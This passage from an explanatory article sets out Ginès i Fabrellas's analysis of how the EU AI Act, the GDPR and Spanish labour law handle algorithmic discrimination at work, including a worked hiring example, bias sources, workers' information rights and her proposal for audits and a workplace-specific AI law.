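In the guide, Ginès i Fabrellas says that companies must use relevant, complete and sufficiently representative data, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and correct them. These requirements come from Article 10, which concerns the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system. A deployer has a narrower duty under Article 26(4). It must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

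A supermarket might buy a program to rank job applicants that was trained on thousands of old CVs from other companies. The supermarket will never see this training data. The input data is the applications it receives. It could breach Article 26(4) by entering forms with half the work history missing, but not by failing to find a bias in the old CVs.

The distinction is less clear when the employer supplies its best performers' CVs to train the software. The provider has to examine them because they are training data, but the employer chose them and knows best how it judged performance. If the retraining substantially modifies the system, the employer may become the provider.

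Since July 2026 the Act has made it easier for employers to check for bias. To find out whether software disadvantages disabled applicants, for example, a company may need to know who is disabled, but the GDPR restricts how it can process such sensitive data. The new Article 4a allows deployers to process this data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. Orrick notes that the amendment does not require anyone to check for bias.

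An employer would still be wise to follow Ginès i Fabrellas's advice. As Cristofolini explains, a worker generally does not have to prove under EU equality law that her employer meant to discriminate. A company that never tested its software therefore could not defend itself simply by saying that it didn't mean to discriminate.

### Training staff

Ginès i Fabrellas's advice on AI literacy was slightly stricter than even the original Article 4. That version, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 4* page, required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy only "to their best extent".

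The 2026 amendments weakened the duty, but it is still broad. It covers every AI system, including an office chatbot, and extends to contractors who use AI on the company's behalf. On its *AI literacy* page, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, interprets the duty as requiring neither certificates nor an AI officer. It recommends that companies keep records of their training, because a lack of literacy could breach a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

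The change does not lower the standard for people who oversee high-risk systems. From December 2027, Article 26(2) will require them to have the necessary competence and training, so a general online course on chatbots is unlikely to be enough for a recruiter who supervises a ranking program.

### Necessity and environmental impact

The last point in Ginès i Fabrellas's guide is that a system that monitors performance could meet every requirement of the Act and still be illegal if it intensifies work so much that it harms employees' physical or mental health. In her *Labos* article, she cites a press report that Amazon warehouse workers skipped toilet breaks to keep their jobs. Better documentation or more accurate measurement would not solve that problem.

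She therefore advises companies to ask whether they need a high-risk system and whether a less invasive alternative exists. For instance, a warehouse that wants to find out why orders are late could measure delays at each stage of packing instead of tracking every worker's movements. She acknowledges that the Act doesn't explicitly require this test. The GDPR requires part of it, because a data protection impact assessment must consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Her test is broader because it covers the whole system, not only its use of personal data.

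She also wants companies to analyse the environmental impact of a system before introducing it. The Act does not require this of employers, but recital 27 includes "social and environmental well-being" among seven non-binding ethical principles, as Mercader Uguina and Velasco Pardo (2025) note in *El impacto en lo laboral del Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial*. Ginès i Fabrellas does not say how to measure the impact or how much weight to give it. An employer that buys software over the internet will rarely know how much energy the software uses, so it may be able to do little more than ask the provider and avoid using AI where a simpler program would do.

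## Where does she think the Act falls short of what workers need?

Ginès i Fabrellas mainly objects that the AI Act does not give workers the information they would need to prove that an algorithm discriminated against them. Under the Act, they can learn that an employer uses AI, and sometimes what part the AI played in a decision. But neither they nor their representatives have a right to figures on how a system treats women compared with men, or older applicants compared with younger ones. She wants a separate law on algorithms at work to fill that gap.

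### Compliant but illegal

She warns in Esade's guide that a system that complies with the Act can still be illegal if it intensifies work until people's health suffers. The Act does not limit how fast an employer may ask people to work.

In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) make the same point about the GDPR, under which a company can process data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets. They cite a study by Eurofound, an EU research agency, that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This doesn't prove that the software causes the exhaustion, because employers may most closely monitor jobs that were already hard.

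Exhausted workers at least know that something is wrong, but a job applicant rejected by software usually doesn't know whether it treated her worse than other people. Most of Ginès i Fabrellas's argument is about this problem.

### Three sources of bias

In her *Labos* article, Ginès i Fabrellas traces algorithmic discrimination to the variables a system uses, the data developers train it on, or the correlations it finds.

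As an example of a biased variable, she cites a T-Mobile job advertisement on Facebook that the company showed only to people aged 18 to 30. A US court dismissed the resulting case on procedural grounds.

She considers training data the main cause of algorithmic discrimination and probably the hardest to deal with, because the data available usually record past decisions, including unfair ones. Her example is Amazon's experimental recruitment tool, which learned to prefer men after Amazon trained it on ten years of hiring, mostly of men. She writes that the tool automatically discarded women's CVs. A milder account also supports her point about the data. In *Una nueva agenda de gobernanza algorítmica para la negociación colectiva*, Villa Fombuena (2025) writes that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and lowered the scores of graduates of women's colleges.

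The third source is proxies, meaning information that stands in for something the employer can't observe. Some companies have a legitimate interest in predicting how long an applicant will stay, and use the distance between the person's home and the workplace to do it. But where housing in the city centre is expensive, people who live far away are more likely to be poor or migrants, so the software can exclude them without using any data on income or origin.

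### Existing law and its critics

Ginès i Fabrellas thinks equality law can deal with all three without new legal categories. "These are not new problems, but problems that have been amplified," she says in Esade's *Algorithms and discrimination in the workplace*. Most cases will be indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. One of her examples is software that gives lower scores to people with career breaks, which hurts applicants who were ill or who stopped work to care for relatives. If the software uses a protected trait itself, as in the T-Mobile advertisement, the discrimination is direct. She also classes Amazon's tool as direct discrimination.

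Other Spanish labour lawyers disagree with Ginès i Fabrellas. She names Carmen Sáez Lara, Daniel Pérez del Prado and Adrián Todolí Signes as favouring broader protection against discrimination, but only in a footnote and without discussing their reasons. One possible reason is that software can disadvantage groups that no equality law mentions, such as people who apply from an old phone. An advantage of her own position is that workers can use existing law now, provided they have evidence.

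Under Article 181.2 of Spain's law on the labour courts, a claimant only has to show indications of discrimination, and the employer must then prove that it had an objective and reasonable justification. Ginès i Fabrellas cites *Kenny*, a 2013 ruling of the EU Court of Justice, for the point that statistics can serve as such an indication.

### The figures a claimant needs

An invented example shows which statistics matter. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a supermarket chain, whose software decides which applications a recruiter will see.

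| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 400 | 600 |
| Passed the automated screen | 60 | 150 |
| Rejected | 340 | 450 |
| Pass rate | 15% | 25% |

If women had passed at the same rate as men, 100 of them would have passed instead of 60. If the software were equally likely to pass a woman or a man, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 7,000 times. A court could reasonably treat that as an indication of discrimination. The employer might still win, for instance if the job required a forklift licence that fewer of the women held, but it would have to show that.

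A woman among the 340 knows only her own result. Even a leaked list of everyone the software rejected would mislead her, because it would contain more men than women. She needs to know how many women and men applied and how many of each passed, and only the employer or its software supplier has those numbers. Ginès i Fabrellas calls comparing results by sex at each stage of selection essential for detecting discrimination. The comparison works less well for small employers, because if only 40 women and 60 men had applied, the same percentage gap could easily be due to chance.

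Workers could also build a case by learning how the software works, but Ginès i Fabrellas sees several obstacles. Companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets and worry that applicants would game them. Systems built with machine learning can be so complex that nobody can fully explain their decisions. Some correlations are too odd for anyone to suspect. Gild, a start-up that scored programmers for technology companies, found that good coders tended to visit a particular Japanese manga website. Ginès i Fabrellas thinks this could disadvantage women because of the sexual content of much manga, but a rejected programmer would be unlikely to think of asking about it. People are also less likely to feel discriminated against by a system that looks mathematical and neutral.

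In Esade's *Opening the black box* (2026), she adds that many employers buy their algorithms and don't have full access to information about how those algorithms work. Such an employer could be unable to answer a worker's questions even if it wanted to.

Claimants still have some options. In *Meister* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can help establish a presumption of discrimination. Workers can also challenge a rule they already know about. Ginès i Fabrellas (2024) cites a 2020 decision against Deliveroo by a court in Bologna in *Sesgos y discriminación algorítmica*, her slides for a union course. Riders knew that cancelling a shift late lowered their score whatever the reason, so their unions could challenge the rule without data on pass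 rates. Her argument is strongest where nobody outside the company knows the rule.

### What three laws let workers find out

Three laws give workers or their representatives some information about algorithms, but none requires an employer to disclose the pass rates in the example.

| Law | Who gets the information | What they get | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 with Articles 13 to 15 | The person affected | The logic and consequences of fully automated decisions | Decisions with real human involvement; results by group |
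| Spanish Workers' Statute, Article 64.4(d) | Workers' representatives | Parameters, rules and instructions, even if a human makes the decision | Results by group |
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | Those affected and, for the notice, workers' representatives | Notice that a high-risk system is in use; for some decisions, an explanation | Detail for representatives; results by group |

Ginès i Fabrellas reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban on fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, subject to exceptions. She thinks employers could use the exception for decisions necessary to enter into or perform a contract. The people affected then have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In Esade's *Do riders have the right to know the algorithm?*, she takes this to mean the variables, their relative weight, and what happens to someone who scores badly.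 It doesn't include the code, which may be a trade secret and which most workers couldn't read.

In her *Labos* article, she adds the training data to that list and argues that a biased dataset should be enough on its own to shift the burden of proof to the employer. Spain's data protection authority and its labour ministry also think companies should provide information about training data, but the GDPR doesn't mention training data, so an employer can dispute that it has this duty.

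A bigger limit is that these rights do not apply if a human plays a meaningful part in the decision. Ginès i Fabrellas interprets this limit narrowly. If software ranks the applicants and a recruiter interviews only those at the top, she says, the software alone has decided about everyone else. The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 supports her interpretation, because the court treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it.

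Article 64.4(d) of the Workers' Statute, which the Rider Law introduced, covers decisions that humans make with an algorithm's help. It also gives the information to workers' representatives, who can notice a pattern more easily than one applicant can. But in her 2021 editorial on the law, she called it a "missed opportunity", and in her union slides she says its scope is unclear and companies often fail to comply. Disclosing parameters and rules also reveals little about a system that has learned its rules from data.

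She accepts that the AI Act adds new information rights, but calls it "partial" regulation. She says it doesn't specify what information employers must provide, and that representatives learn only that a system is in use, not its characteristics. This is a fair reading of the notice duty in Article 26. The explanation under Article 86 contains more, but it goes to one person and covers one decision. The woman in the example might learn that a career break lowered her score without learning whether the software rejected women more often than men. The provider's instructions should include the system's performance for particular groups "when appropriate", but under the Act those instructions go to the employer.

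Spanish equality law offers another route. Companies with at least 50 workers must negotiate an equality plan based on a diagnosis that covers recruitment. Representatives could ask for pass rates at that point, although the law doesn't expressly require figures for each stage of an automated screen. These plans also deal with sex rather than race, age or disability.

### Her proposal

In the *Labos* article, Ginès i Fabrellas proposes a specific law for AI and algorithms at work, covering decisions with and without human involvement. Following a 2022 guide by Spain's labour ministry, she wants employers to tell workers and their representatives:

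- which technology they use, for which decisions, and how far a qualified human is involved;
- how the system works, including its variables and rules, the profiles it creates, its training data, its error rates and the results of any audits;
- what the decisions can mean for someone's chances of getting or keeping a job, or for their working conditions.

She also wants independent audits before a system comes into use, periodic audits of its impact afterwards, and a right for workers' representatives to see the results.

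The periodic audits matter most for her argument because they would produce the missing figures. Audits would work even on systems that nobody can explain, because an auditor can compare pass rates without understanding why the software preferred one applicant to another. In Esade's article on workplace discrimination, she goes further and calls for a ban on non-transparent algorithms at work, along with facial recognition. Banning non-transparent algorithms could rule out most machine learning unless legislators defined "transparent" loosely, and good audits might make the ban unnecessary.

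Her article doesn't settle who would pay the auditors or how they would stay independent, which matters if the employer chooses them. Auditors also need to know which group each applicant belongs to. Sex and age are easy to establish, but employers often don't know an applicant's ethnicity or disability, and applicants may not want to reveal them.

### What platform workers already have

Ginès i Fabrellas takes her model for impact audits partly from the Platform Work Directive, an EU law adopted in 2024 for people who find work through apps. Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how decisions made or supported by automated systems affect working conditions and equal treatment. Platforms must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and send them the results. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps that may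 include changing or abandoning the system.

A platform could hardly evaluate equal treatment without comparing groups, so Article 10 should produce something close to the figures in the supermarket example. Her proposal is stricter, because the directive lets the platform evaluate itself and doesn't require an audit before the system starts. The directive also doesn't cover conventional employment. A delivery rider's representatives have a right to the evaluation, but a warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software has no equivalent right. Ginès i Fabrellas argues that the AI Act's classification of AI at work as high-risk justifies better protection for other workers.

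The directive is too new to show whether such evaluations work. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and on that day the European Commission was still urging them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

### Does she ask too much of the Act, or too little?

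One defence of the Act is that Article 2(11) lets the EU and its member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and encourage or allow more favourable collective agreements. Spain could therefore introduce the audits she wants without waiting for the EU. She asks for an additional law rather than a rewritten AI Act, so this would fit her proposal. But workers gain nothing from this permission to legislate until the EU or a member state uses it.

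One could also reply that the GDPR now offers more than it did when she wrote. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company could explain, for example, how different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

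The ruling answers much of her complaint that the GDPR's information rights are vague, and it supports her view that people need an explanation more than they need the code. It does not give anyone results broken down by group, but an explanation that mentions a career break could still lead an applicant to suspect indirect discrimination. Ten such explanations collected by a union would be more useful than one.

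The GDPR route may also narrow. The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR through another "Digital Omnibus", separate from the one that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes this would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. As first proposed in November 2025, the changes would let companies refuse people's requests for access to their data if the requests were made for purposes other than data protection. An employer could argue that gathering evidence for a discrimination claim is such a purpose.

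Villa Fombuena has a more basic objection to relying on transparency. She thinks knowing how a system works does not protect workers who cannot influence its design or challenge it. In her model, workers' representatives take part from the system's design and testing through to its withdrawal, and collective agreements set limits. An agreement might ban automated dismissals or exclude location data from outside working hours. She also wants an impact assessment specific to the workplace, which employers would have to negotiate.

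This is a good objection to disclosure on its own. The supermarket's representatives could learn that women pass at 15% and men at 25%, and the company could carry on until someone sued. But in her union slides, Ginès i Fabrellas also calls for collective agreements that require negotiation before an employer introduces a system, limit which technology is allowed and make audits compulsory. She also argues that introducing automated decisions is a significant change in work organisation, so Article 64.5 of the Workers' Statute already requires employers to inform and consult representatives beforehand.

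The two scholars differ mainly on how early representatives should get involved. Villa Fombuena's model suits a company that builds its own software. If an employer buys a finished product, as Ginès i Fabrellas says many do, the supplier has made the design decisions long before the workforce hears of it. Representatives can then bargain only over whether to buy it, how to configure it and when to stop using it.

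Aloisi and De Stefano also want bargaining. They cite an OECD experiment in three German companies in which consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. Three companies are too few to show that this would happen generally, but the result is some evidence that involving workers doesn't have to make AI less useful.

### Proposals in Madrid and Brussels

Ginès i Fabrellas has kept to this position since 2024, as the title of her chapter for Esade's latest labour-market report shows. In Esade's June 2026 article on transparency, she used "algorithmic insecurity" to describe the situation of platform workers who don't know how the algorithm decides.

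Legislators have slowly moved toward her position. Spain's government approved a draft law on the good use and governance of AI on 26 May 2026 and sent it to parliament. According to Esade, the draft strengthens algorithmic transparency and requires effective human supervision wherever AI may affect fundamental rights. But it covers AI in general, and she has asked for a law specifically about work.

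The EU proposals are closer to what she wants. In December 2025, the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) recommended that the Commission act, citing Article 153 of the EU treaty, the labour-law basis that the AI Act lacks. MEPs wanted humans to have the final say on dismissals, contract renewals and changes to pay, according to Poland Insight's *MEPs Call for EU Rules on Algorithmic Management* (2026). The Commission replied in March 2026 without committing to legislation, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026).

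By July the European Commission had made algorithmic management one of five priorities for a planned Quality Jobs Act. Its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) promises more transparent, human-centred decisions and protection from excessive monitoring, but doesn't mention audits or results by group. The Commission is due to publish its proposal on 15 December 2026, and unions are already asking it to rework the text, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026). The Parliament and national governments would have to agree on the proposal before any employer had to comply.
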